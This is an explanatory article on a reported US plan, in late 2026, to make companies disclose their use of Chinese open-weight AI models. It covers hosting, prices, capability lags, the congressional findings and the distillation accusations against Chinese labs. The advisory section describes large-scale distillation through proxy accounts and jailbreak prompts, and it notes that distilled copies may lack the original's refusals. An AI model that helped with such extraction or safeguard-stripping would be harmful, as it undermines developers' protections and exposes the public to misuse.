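# US disclosure rules for Chinese open-weight AI models: the November 2026 debate

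## The plan and the models it concerns

On 18 November 2026, Reuters reported that the Trump administration was considering whether to make US companies disclose publicly that they use Chinese AI models. Three people told Reuters that the Treasury and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) had discussed requiring companies to post the information on their websites. It was unclear whether the idea was gaining support inside the administration or would ever go through formal rulemaking, and no agency had adopted a disclosure requirement. The Hindustan Times ran the story that day and AsiaOne later carried it at length, both under the title *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026).

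The models that worry officials most are ones that anybody can download, so it helps to know what the download contains.

### Weights, and where the data goes

A large language model is a very long list of numbers and a fixed procedure for doing arithmetic with them. During training, a computer adjusts the numbers, called weights or parameters, until the model predicts text well. To answer a question, the computer splits it into tokens (short words or pieces of words), turns the tokens into numbers, and uses them to calculate the answer one token at a time. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest Chinese model at issue, has 3 trillion parameters, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026).

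OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models (the numbers learned in training) on servers they control, and sell access. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can run or alter the model. Publishing the weights alone does not make a model open source in the strict sense. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases with the Open Source Initiative's definition, and none included the account of the training data that the definition requires. A company that downloads the weights therefore has to take their history on trust.

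Because people can copy the file, "using a Chinese model" covers situations that differ greatly in what happens to the data. If an employee types a customer's complaint into DeepSeek's own app, or the company's software sends it through DeepSeek's API (an interface that lets programs exchange requests over the internet), the complaint goes to servers that the Chinese developer runs or rents. The developer can then read and keep it.

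Now suppose the company has downloaded the weights and runs them on its own machines in Virginia, which is called self-hosting. The complaint stays on those machines, because the weights are a file of numbers and open no network connection of their own. Many companies would rather not run the hardware, so they rent the model from an American host that has downloaded the same file, a form of third-party hosting. The complaint then goes to the host, under the host's contract, and not to China. Airbnb told Reuters that it uses its Chinese models only through US-based providers.

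The name of a model does not show who receives customers' words. In October the price tracker ModelIndex.ai listed 31 providers for a single DeepSeek model, in *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash API Pricing & Speed* (2026). Two companies could post the same notice, "we use DeepSeek", even if only one of them sends its customers' words to the developer.

### Derivatives and distillation

Anyone who has the weights can also train them further, for instance on a law firm's documents or a retailer's support chats. The resulting derivative model keeps much of the original's behaviour and can carry any name its maker chooses. Programmers who pick Composer 2 from a menu see no Chinese name, although Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built the model on a version of Kimi, according to AsiaOne's text of the Reuters story.

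In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions, collects the answers, and trains another model, usually a smaller one, to produce similar answers. The developer doesn't need the strong model's weights, so this works on closed models too. US officials accuse Chinese labs of doing this to American models. A distilled model need not contain any of the strong model's weights, so its origin is much harder to identify from its file than a derivative's.

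### DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot

Reuters named three model families. DeepSeek is a start-up in Hangzhou that upset American assumptions about Chinese AI in 2025. In September 2026 it released V4.1-Flash, a model with 552 billion parameters, under the MIT License, which permits commercial use (Franzen, 2026, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*). The model is a "mixture of experts", which means it uses only part of its network for each token. This keeps the running cost down.

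Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, makes the Qwen models. Airbnb's customer service agent runs on one.

Moonshot AI, based in Beijing, makes the Kimi models. It unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July and stopped taking new subscribers three days later because demand exceeded its computing capacity. It still planned to publish the model's weights within days. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, argued that giving the weights away made practical sense because once others can host the model, it spreads on their computing power instead of Moonshot's. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of K3, in October and published its weights on 4 November.

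According to Reuters, customers choose the Chinese models because they cost less than those of OpenAI and Anthropic and perform well enough. Control is another attraction. A company that holds the weights can retrain them on its own material, and can keep a version for as long as it likes because no supplier can retire it.

Running a model from its weights also takes work. In a survey by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 79% of developers used open models and 71% used closed ones, with half using both, but open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. The most common complaint was the cost of infrastructure, at 27%, while only 17% said the models were not good enough. The survey covers open models from every country, so it doesn't show what developers think of Chinese ones in particular.

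### What the models cost

Developers and hosts charge by the token, with a higher price for the text the model writes (output) than for the text a customer sends in (input). Two American flagships, Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's top model, each cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) and ModelIndex.ai's *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026), respectively. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs $2 and $10 through Moonshot's API, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5, as Willison noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) on the day it came out.

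Estimating a bill from these prices requires a realistic mix of input and output tokens. OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers reach models from dozens of labs through a single API, provides one in its *State of AI 2026* (2026). In October, the average request there from an agent, a program that calls a model repeatedly to finish a task, ran to 86,200 tokens, and 99% of agents' tokens were input. At those averages, a company whose agents use a billion tokens a month would make about 11,600 requests, with 990 million tokens of input and 10 million of output. With Fable 5.2, the input would cost 990 × $8 = $7,920 and the output 10 × $40 = $400, for a total of $8,320.

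| Model | Developer | Weights | Input / output, per million tokens | Monthly bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic, US | closed | $8 / $40 | $8,320 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI, US | closed | $8 / $40 | $8,320 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI, China | open | $2 / $10 | $2,080 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI, US | closed | $2 / $10 | $2,080 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, peak hours | DeepSeek, China | open | $0.30 / $1.20 | $309 |
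| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, off-peak | DeepSeek, China | open | $0.15 / $0.60 | $155 |
| GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI, US | closed | $0.10 / $0.50 | $104 |

The Sol price comes from ModelIndex.ai's *GPT-6.2 Sol API Pricing & Speed* (2026), and the Luna price comes from Franzen's *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (2026).

Real bills for agents are lower because agents repeatedly resend the same files and instructions, which providers store in a cache and charge less for. If nine-tenths of the input came from the cache, the Astra bill would fall to about $1,548 and the off-peak DeepSeek bill to about $24. The Astra bill would then be 66 times the DeepSeek bill, up from 54 times.

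So the Chinese models are far cheaper than the American flagships. They are not cheaper than everything American. Kimi K3.1 Pro has the same list price as GPT-6.2 Sol, and Luna undercuts DeepSeek's own API by a third. (None of this is a price per finished job: models differ in how many tokens they need for one.)

Open weights do have the advantage of competition between hosts. In ModelIndex.ai's October listing, a host called Morph offered V4.1-Flash at $0.023 and $0.424, which would reduce the same bill to $27 before caching. Rivals cannot download Luna and undercut OpenAI in this way, although OpenAI can cut the price itself at any time.

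A company that runs the weights on its own hardware pays for the machines, even when they are idle, instead of paying per token. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3.1 Pro takes up three terabytes, more than any single AI chip holds. Smaller open models need less hardware but perform worse. Mozilla put the best open model that fits on a single server ten points below the top of the index it used, and the best that fits on one graphics chip 23 points below.

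### How far behind the best closed models they are

The most recent measurement, from 3 December, is in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Raschka took each leading open-weight model's score on the Progress Index, published by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and found the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as high. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. The leading model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

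The lag is therefore about three months for the leading Chinese model and six for the leading American one. By this measure, a US company that insists on having the weights but will not use Chinese models gives up about three months of progress. Such a company could not yet choose Ergo when Reuters published its story, because Amazon released the weights only on 1 December. The American open-weight models that Reuters listed were Meta's Muse Glimmer, Nvidia's Nemotron and Reflection AI's Beam.

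Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out, and it will keep growing by a day each day until someone publishes a better open model. Raschka also points out that the labs may have reached these scores earlier with models they keep private, so the lag behind the real frontier could be longer.

Other estimates are similar. Epoch AI, a research group with its own composite index, estimates that the best open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. Mozilla estimated a lag of about 4.4 months, using data on the length of tasks that models can complete.

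An average like this hides large differences between types of work. In Mozilla's September comparison, Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, scored 88.3 on terminal tasks, about level with OpenAI's Sol at 88.8. On expert-graded professional work, Claude Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points, which by the usual formula means winning about 63% of head-to-head comparisons. Most of those results came from the vendors' own tests. A company that wants a coding agent might find no gap worth paying for, while a consultancy might find a large one.

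### How much people use them

The three most popular models on OpenRouter in October, by tokens, were Chinese. In the week of 5 to 11 October, Chinese companies' models held the top five places, according to *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash came first with 41 trillion tokens, and models from Z.ai, Xiaomi, StepFun and Tencent took the next four places.

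Chinese models accounted for at least 53% of the platform's tokens in the week to 22 November. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* reports 111 trillion tokens for Chinese models and 19 trillion for US models, out of a total of 210 trillion. Comparing only the Chinese and US figures would overstate the Chinese share at 85%, because they leave out 80 trillion tokens, apparently by counting only the nine most used models.

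Token counts are also an odd measure of popularity, because OpenRouter counts a file again every time an agent rereads it. In November agents sent 79% of the tokens on the platform but made only 21% of the requests. OpenRouter reports that open-weight models from all countries handled 78% of tokens in the week of 23 November, but closed models took nearly three-quarters of customers' spending. Customers send bulk work to cheap models and pay more for the hard parts. DeepSeek leads in tokens, and by Mozilla's reading of OpenRouter's data, it also overtook Google in number of requests on 3 August, after Google had led for 51 weeks.

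The larger problem is that OpenRouter's figures omit traffic on cloud platforms and companies' own servers. OpenRouter warns in its *LLM Rankings* that the figures describe neither the whole market nor use of a developer's own API. Figures from a second marketplace, Vercel's AI Gateway, are consistent with OpenRouter's. Open-weight models processed 56% of tokens there in August, according to Kitson (2026) in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, but that figure also combines Chinese models with others. OpenRouter's customers are all over the world, so its ranking cannot show how many US companies use a Chinese model, which is what a disclosure rule would be about.

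Qwen and Kimi show how much corporate use OpenRouter's ranking can miss. Reuters described companies using both models, but neither was in the top ten in early September or the top five in that October week. Thomson Reuters, for example, substantially retrained Qwen and runs it entirely inside its own infrastructure, where no marketplace would count it.

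## The administration's case for public notices instead of a ban

Three people told Reuters that some Trump administration officials want to discourage US companies from relying on Chinese AI models, but without a ban or other new restrictions that could anger American industry or Beijing. Reuters called the approach "name and shame". Its report first appeared on 18 November, and AsiaOne carried it on 20 November.

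By then the administration had spent more than a year considering blacklists, sanctions, liability rules and a ban on cloud deals without using any of them against Chinese AI developers, so the notice is easiest to understand as the remaining option.

### What Reuters' sources described

The Treasury and OSTP discussed a plan, still short on detail, that would require a company such as Airbnb to state on its website that it uses a Chinese model. Reuters left open whether the idea had support or would become a formal rule. It also did not report a legal authority for the requirement, a minimum company size, a penalty for failing to disclose, the wording of the notice or a start date.

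The three sources are decent evidence that the conversations took place, but much weaker evidence that they will lead to anything. Reuters named none of the three, and neither the White House nor the Treasury answered its request for comment. No further news of the plan seems to have come out by early December.

The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* names both Airbnb and DoorDash in its subheading as companies the plan would cover, but the article gives only Airbnb as an example. Airbnb's guests interact directly with its Chinese model, while DoorDash, by its co-founder's account, uses Kimi for some tasks in an internal system, where customers don't interact with it. A plan that covered DoorDash would therefore apply to internal uses too. Editors often write subheadings themselves, though, so this one is weak evidence of what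 officials intend.

AsiaOne's text also names Thomson Reuters, which owns Reuters, as a Qwen user. Thomson Reuters is based in Canada, and nobody has said whether a rule for "US companies" would cover a foreign company with a large American business.

John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House select committee on China, was the only politician Reuters quoted in favour of disclosure. He called it "an important step". Two days later, he and the chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) called for much more than disclosure in a joint report.

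The offices involved may be significant. Michael Kratsios, who leads OSTP, and Scott Bessent, who leads the Treasury, were among the officials who had most loudly accused Chinese labs of theft that year. Reuters did not mention the Commerce Department, which runs the Entity List, the government's main export blacklist.

### The complaint about copying

For most of 2026, Kratsios and Bessent publicly complained mainly about how Chinese labs build their models, rather than who uses them. On 23 April, Kratsios sent the heads of federal departments a memorandum accusing foreign entities, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale" campaigns to distil American models. In a passage quoted by Asia Times, he wrote that they used tens of thousands of proxy accounts and jailbreaking, or prompts that get a model to ignore its developer's restrictions. He also conceded that copies made this way do not perform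 as well as the originals.

Defense One (2026) noted that Kratsios named no companies in the memo. Anthropic had done so in February, when it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, of having 16 million exchanges with its Claude model through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which could be hard to tell from ordinary use because a busy programmer could have that many in a few weeks. In PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, compared spotting unauthorised distillation to "looking for needles in an enormous haystack".

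The memo's remedy was modest. Kratsios committed the administration to sharing information and coordinating defences, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had gone further the day before by advancing the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would have the government publish a list of the entities responsible and would authorise sanctions against them. In the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Supports Trump Administration's Actions to Stop China's AI Theft* (2026), Moolenaar, an original cosponsor of the bill, said the memo complemented Congress's work.

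Talk of punishment increased in July, after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3. Bessent told Fox Business on 21 July that the government would examine Chinese open-weight models for stolen technology and could sanction their makers (SiliconANGLE, *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers*, 2026). Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model.

Both men defended open models in general. Kratsios wrote on X that legitimate distillation is vital to open innovation, but that covert distillation on an industrial scale is unacceptable. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) describes the administration as distinguishing small-scale or authorised distillation, which it treats as a normal part of AI development, from large-scale copying through fraudulent accounts or in breach of an American company's terms. Bessent wrote that sanctions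 and Entity List designations "will be on the table" for Chinese firms whose conduct amounted to theft.

### The measures that stalled

Officials had been considering penalties like these since 2025. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), published on 20 July, reported that officials who did not want regulation to stifle innovation had blocked four attempts from 2025. Most of the detail comes from one unnamed person close to the administration. SiliconANGLE noted on 21 July that officials had also distanced themselves from the suggestion that a ban was coming.

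The Entity List seems to have come closest to being used. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) summarised a Reuters report that an interagency committee had approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies to the list in 2025. The administration then held the listings back because it was wary of escalating tensions with Beijing. Axios gave a different explanation, but both may be true, since concern for innovation and concern for relations with China were both reasons to avoid restrictions.

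If DeepSeek were listed, American suppliers would need a licence to sell to it, and such licences are hard to get. Axios described the effect as cutting off US access to the models, which is probably too strong for open weights. The list controls what Americans send to a listed company, and downloading a file that is already public sends the company nothing of value. Users would more likely be affected indirectly, because cautious lawyers and cloud hosts would drop a listed company's models whether or not the rules required it.

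Treasury sanctions could do more, because they usually bar Americans from dealing with the named company at all. American customers would have to stop paying Moonshot for its API. It is less clear whether sanctions would affect a customer who already holds Moonshot's weights and pays it nothing. Bessent had made sanctions depend on evidence of theft. In September three federal agencies declared that Moonshot and five other Chinese companies had carried out malicious distillation, but no sanctions had followed when Reuters published its story in November. A lack of official findings therefore doesn't seem to be the obstacle. Relations with Beijing may be the reason, though this is a guess.

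Another 2025 idea was an executive order allowing US companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. The order would have applied to the American hosts through which companies like Airbnb use Qwen. It might have been no milder than a ban, because nobody can currently guarantee that a large model has no hidden flaws, and many hosts would probably have dropped the Chinese models.

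The Commerce Department also circulated draft rules in the summer of 2025, based on its powers to secure domestic supply chains. Unlike the Entity List, such rules could presumably have restricted the use of a model inside the United States.

The mildest idea was an advisory from the National Security Agency (NSA) and the White House Office of the National Cyber Director on the threats from Chinese AI labs. It would have banned nothing, but Axios's source thought it would have discouraged American companies from using the models, which makes it the idea most similar to the disclosure plan. Officials who wanted to protect innovation blocked even this advisory, which is a bad sign for the disclosure plan unless the people making such decisions have changed.

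Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser whom Axios counted among the voices for restraint, had left by July, and the national security hawks had grown louder. Yet the harsher measures failed again. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* summarises New York Times reporting that White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick spent several weeks that summer debating what to do about Chinese open models. Five of the newspaper's sources said the options included sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on US cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers.

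The cloud ban would have kept Moonshot or Alibaba from renting American servers or selling their models through an American cloud company. No draft is public, so it is unclear whether the ban would also have stopped a cloud company from running a copy of their models that it had downloaded itself.

The administration backed away from restrictions after an outcry from Silicon Valley and turned to making American models more competitive. Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta were among the companies behind a 24 July letter opposing broad restrictions, according to TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026). Officials had therefore already faced one industry backlash when Reuters' sources spoke in November of restrictions that could anger companies.

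The security argument for acting quickly had also weakened. Axios reported that new cybersecurity fears had helped revive talk of a ban. Three days later, the British and American governments' AI testing institutes published a joint evaluation of Kimi K3, which found that its cyber capabilities were significantly below those of other frontier models.

An outright ban could also have been nearly impossible to enforce because the weights are downloadable, as Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* pointed out. Companies already have the files, and outsiders can't see a model running on a private server.

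The framework for government review of new AI models that the White House settled in August does not cover Chinese open models. Developers may voluntarily submit closed models before release, and the framework explicitly places no restriction on open models after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework was never going to be the right tool for Kimi or Qwen, and that officials were still negotiating access and procurement separately.

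In the summer, officials discussed procurement limits, which are rules on which models federal agencies may buy or use. These would bind only the government and its suppliers, and Silicon Valley and Beijing would probably object to them less strongly than to sanctions. Yet officials did not adopt them, and nobody has reported why. Negotiations may simply be unfinished.

Chan gave Axios a more general explanation for the restraint. He said that the best open models are largely Chinese and that the administration seemed "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition. David Sacks, an outside White House adviser on AI, had made a similar argument on X in July, accusing the leading closed labs of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source rivals. On this view, almost any measure that hurts Kimi or Qwen helps OpenAI and Anthropic, so officials who dislike both Chinese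 competition and a closed oligopoly have reason to look for a weak measure.

One of Axios's sources had expected this in July. The source described what was happening as "slower and more durable" than a ban, consisting of procurement rules, Entity List threats and public pressure campaigns aimed at US companies that use Chinese models. A compulsory website notice also puts public pressure on these companies, but does so through a legal requirement.

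### The September advisory and the summit

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They reported that six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) had extracted billions of tokens from American models over millions of requests. The agencies judged that the Chinese government was likely aware of the extraction, and wrote that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy.

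According to the agencies, the companies get around regional blocks by going through "transfer stations", grey-market proxies that hide who is sending the requests. They buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers. When an American lab blocks one route, software switches the requests to another. Some requests are meant to draw out a model's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before an answer, which is useful for training another model to reason.

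The agencies also accuse Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, and the earlier K2 on data from GPT-4o. They say Alibaba used several Claude models and GPT-5 in late 2025 to improve, among other things, how its models handle customer service. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, although the agencies draw no connection and Airbnb may use an older version.

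The entries for DeepSeek and Moonshot list the American models that each company queried and the skills it was after, which is far more detail than Kratsios offered in April. They contain no account records, sample exchanges or comparisons of outputs that an outsider could check. Intelligence agencies often withhold such evidence to protect their methods, so its absence doesn't suggest that the charges are false, but readers have to take them on the agencies' authority. The Chinese embassy called the allegations "unfounded".

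The dates in the DeepSeek entry are also inconsistent. The agencies write that DeepSeek copied a dozen American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But R1 came out in January 2025, and the dozen include OpenAI's GPT-5, released that August, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released at the end of September. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, in which case the copying went on longer than they wrote. This looks more like careless drafting than invention, but it is a reason not to rely on the details.

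The timing makes the claim about Kimi K3 at least possible. According to Raschka's comparison of open and closed models, Fable 5 was public by early June, and Moonshot unveiled K3 on 17 July. Five or six weeks would be enough to collect Fable 5's answers and use them late in training, but probably not to build a model of K3's size around them.

The advisory's most important feature for the disclosure plan is that its recommendations are for American AI companies with models to protect, not for companies deciding whether to use Qwen. The agencies recommend three immediate steps: detecting suspicious accounts, subtly altering the answers that suspected copiers receive, and sharing intelligence across companies. The advisory that officials dropped in 2025 would have addressed companies considering Qwen, and the website notice would again raise the question of whether they should use it.

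Xi Jinping arrived at the White House on 24 September, sixteen days after the advisory came out. Industry officials had told the New York Times that they expected no hard measures before the visit, and none came. The administration was evidently willing to accuse Chinese companies publicly just before a summit, but not to penalise them.

The visit alone can't explain why October and half of November also passed without penalties. Reuters' sources still cited Beijing's possible anger as a reason to prefer notices, so the caution seems to have outlasted the summit. But by then, according to Reuters, cases of Nvidia chips smuggled to China without punishment had brought renewed calls in Washington for a tougher line. A notice would give officials a way to respond to those calls.

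### The argument for a notice

No official seems to have defended the plan on the record, so the case for it has to be inferred from its reported aim and what happened to the alternatives. That case is stronger than the phrase "name and shame" suggests.

A notice would be cheap because a company that knows which models it runs only has to add a line to a web page, and the government needs no licensing office. The company can also keep using the model. For the business in the earlier price comparison, a ban that pushed it from Kimi K3.1 Pro to Claude Fable 5.2 would cost $6,240 a month at list prices. With a notice, the business could decide whether its customers mind the Chinese model enough to justify switching. If GPT-6.2 Sol can do the same work, the business could switch to that at no extra cost per token, and a ban would hurt it much less. The low cost of a notice depends on companies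 knowing which models are in the software they buy, and many may not.

A notice requirement would be easy to undo. If the risk turns out to be small, the government can drop the requirement and companies can delete the notice. Blacklisting a company is harder to reverse, because taking it off the list becomes a concession to Beijing, and by then its American customers have rebuilt their products on something else. Since nobody yet knows how dangerous a Chinese model on an American server is, there is a good case for starting with the measure that would do the least damage if it proved mistaken.

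Public notices would let customers find out when a company uses a Chinese model, which they currently have no good way to do. An Airbnb guest, for example, can't tell from a chat window that a reply came from Qwen. Some people will care because of privacy, some because they don't want to reward copying, and many won't care. The notices would also give the government a first rough count of the US companies that use Chinese models. If a researcher found a backdoor in a model, meaning hidden behaviour that a secret trigger sets off, the notices would show whom to warn.

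The notice fits what Kratsios and Bessent have said about open models. It forbids nothing, so Kimi and Qwen can keep competing with OpenAI and Anthropic. It also contains no accusation against any Chinese company, so Beijing should have less to retaliate against than it would with a sanctions list.

But if the notices shame companies into dropping Chinese models, American industry and Beijing will have much the same grievance as they would after a ban. If the notices shame nobody, they will inform the public but fail at their stated purpose. The plan works as intended only if companies worried about their consumer brands give up their Chinese models and the rest carry on. That outcome is plausible, but it has little to do with risk. The notices would embarrass a company like Airbnb, which reaches its Chinese models only through American providers, more than an obscure firm that sends its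 customers' records straight to DeepSeek.

The notice also fits badly with the accusation that led to it. In July, Kratsios distinguished honest distillation from covert copying, but a rule about "Chinese AI models" would apply based on a model's country of origin. American users of Xiaomi and Tencent models would have to post a notice, even though the September advisory names neither company and the users themselves have copied nothing. Moonshot, which the agencies say did copy, would lose only whatever business the notices scared away, and it earns little or nothing from a small company that runs the free weights on its own machines.

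Better drafting could fix some of these problems. A notice meant to inform customers would say who made the model, who runs it, and where their inputs go. Reuters' sources described a notice that would disclose only that a company uses a Chinese model, which is how one would write it if the main purpose were to discourage that use.

A notice requirement may not count as staying out of regulation, because a government that requires a company to publish a statement is regulating it, even if the statement is one line long. Officials who stopped a purely advisory warning in 2025 might well make this argument.

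### The government's own use of Qwen

Two months before Reuters reported the plan, the government itself was using Alibaba's Qwen model. It ran a search tool on the website of the Federal Register, the daily publication in which US agencies announce proposed rules. The National Archives runs the site. The tool was available on Wednesday 16 September, eight days after the FBI and its partners accused Alibaba of copying American models. It disappeared the same day, at about the time people began posting about it on social media. Reuters confirmed this from screenshots and an archived copy of the site's code, but could not establish when the tool first appeared. AsiaOne published the Reuters story as *US government website used AI search tool from China that FBI said* (2026).

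Daniel Castro, the president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, said, "It's one of the most insane things I've ever seen." Moolenaar said no federal entity should use a Chinese model. The obvious objection to the disclosure plan is that the administration is poorly placed to shame Airbnb for using Qwen when it had not kept the model off its own website, or perhaps had not known it was there.

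The charge of hypocrisy is fair, but it doesn't settle whether notices are a good idea, and the episode partly supports them. The tool may have been there unnoticed for some time, and no procurement rule had led to its removal, but it was gone within hours once people noticed it. This is a single case, though, and the federal agency had unusual reasons to hurry because it was a week away from a summit with Xi. A company that saves thousands of dollars a month might not do the same.

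The experts' comments on the risk are harder to reconcile with the plan. Visitors used the tool to browse public comments on proposed rules, so the model handled text that was already public. Anupam Chander, a law professor at Georgetown, saw no immediate cybersecurity risk, though he said this depends on how the model was trained. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the risk depended on whether data had left the government's security boundary and reached systems that Alibaba controls.

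If the National Archives had posted the kind of notice Reuters' sources described, a line on the page would have stated that the search used Alibaba's Qwen. Visitors would have learned the developer's name, which is the fact most likely to alarm them, but the notice would not have answered Warner's question about where the model ran or Chander's about its training.

The administration could answer the charge of hypocrisy by starting with its own agencies, though Reuters' sources mentioned only companies. It needs nobody's consent to make the agencies list the Chinese models they use, and doing so would give some idea of how hard such a list is to compile and whether the public reads it.

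## The case in Congress for disclosure and exclusion from sensitive work

John Moolenaar welcomed the disclosure plan in November, almost seven months after he began investigating companies that use Chinese models. Two days later, he and Andrew Garbarino, the New York Republican who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, published their findings and twelve recommendations. They want Chinese models excluded from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, which a website notice would not achieve.

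### From two letters to a joint report

Chairmen Garbarino and Moolenaar opened their joint investigation on 29 April, six days after Michael Kratsios sent his memo on distillation, by writing to Airbnb and to Anysphere, the company behind Cursor. Airbnb had already said publicly that it relied on Qwen because it was "fast and cheap", and press reports had traced Anysphere's Composer 2 to a Moonshot model. According to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026), the chairmen asked Airbnb for more information about its customer service model and raised with Anysphere the accusation that Moonshot had copied American systems.

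American labs train their models to refuse certain requests, such as help with making weapons or attacking software. Besides complaining about revenue lost to copying, the chairmen argued that a distilled copy can have the original's abilities without its refusals, and that hostile states, terrorists and criminals may then get hold of it.

Chairmen Moolenaar and Garbarino wrote to Airbnb that American firms using these models were "importing an architecture designed to serve the Chinese state". In the House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026), Moolenaar said that Airbnb's and Anysphere's choices threatened critical infrastructure, and that Chinese developers could give the data they collect from the two companies to the Chinese government. If Airbnb uses only American providers, as it says, its guests' data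 should never reach Alibaba.

By the end of July the chairmen had changed their tone. They described "productive discussions" with both companies and wrote to a third, DoorDash. In that letter, quoted in the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026), they accepted that American companies might have practical reasons to use Chinese open-weight models: competitive performance, lower cost, more customisation, and less reliance on a few closed suppliers. They wanted "appropriately tailored safeguards in sensitive and high-risk applications" and better American open-weight models. The industry letter against broad restrictions, published a week earlier, may have influenced them, as may three months of talking to the companies.

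For the final report, they obtained documents, briefings and written answers from the three companies, including records of internal evaluations. They also received classified briefings, consulted AI developers and cybersecurity executives, and held closed-door roundtables with federal agencies, industry and academics, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. These sources are better evidence than the press reports they started from, especially on why companies chose the models.

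The chairmen's inquiries do not provide a basis for estimating what share of US companies use Chinese models. The chairmen questioned a rental platform, a maker of coding tools and a food delivery service, and they picked at least the first two knowing that those companies used Chinese models.

In their April letter to Anysphere, the chairmen wrote that Chinese models had "reportedly" grown from an estimated 1% of the world's AI workloads in late 2024 to 30% a year later. *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks* (2026), published by War on the Rocks four weeks before the letter, gives the same numbers without the hedges. The hedges are warranted because the 30%, like OpenRouter's rankings, must come from a sample of visible traffic. That traffic is worldwide, so the figure is weak evidence of how much American companies use Chinese models.

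### The five findings

The chairmen first find that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy, and that much of this use is hard to track. They attribute the adoption to cost, customisation and near-frontier performance, and say the United States has no open-weight alternative that competes on price and performance. They also find that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models, and that American firms help supply training data. If those firms are selling the data willingly, that part of the progress isn't theft, and a law against distillation would not stop it.

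In one of the other two findings, the chairmen describe the release of open weights as a Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent, and they believe the developers have begun to profit from it. In the other, they find that the risks are growing as the models become more capable, and that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how the models behave.

Of the nineteen pages of findings in the House Homeland Security Committee's document, seven deal with the dependence strategy and about one with how widely Americans use the models and how hard that use is to track. Yet a disclosure rule would produce new information only on the second subject. The short treatment is understandable, since investigators can say little about uses they can't find, but it means that the document's best argument for disclosure is the lack of evidence about how widely the models are used.

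The finding about American alternatives was already weaker by early December. Amazon released the weights of Ergo eleven days after the chairmen published, and many companies could accept its three-month lag behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. It is less clear whether Ergo can compete on price.

### Knowing which models are in use

Two of the recommendations listed in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) fit under the chairmen's heading "Know What Is Running". One is a standard for provenance, the record of which model a system was built on, who developed it and how it changed. The other is an AI bill of materials, a structured list of the models, data and software components in an AI product.

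These measures solve a different problem from the website notice. For example, a bank might buy a customer service chatbot from a software vendor that built it on a retrained version of Qwen sold under the vendor's own brand. If the disclosure plan applied to the bank, the bank would have to tell the public about a Chinese model it may not know it has.

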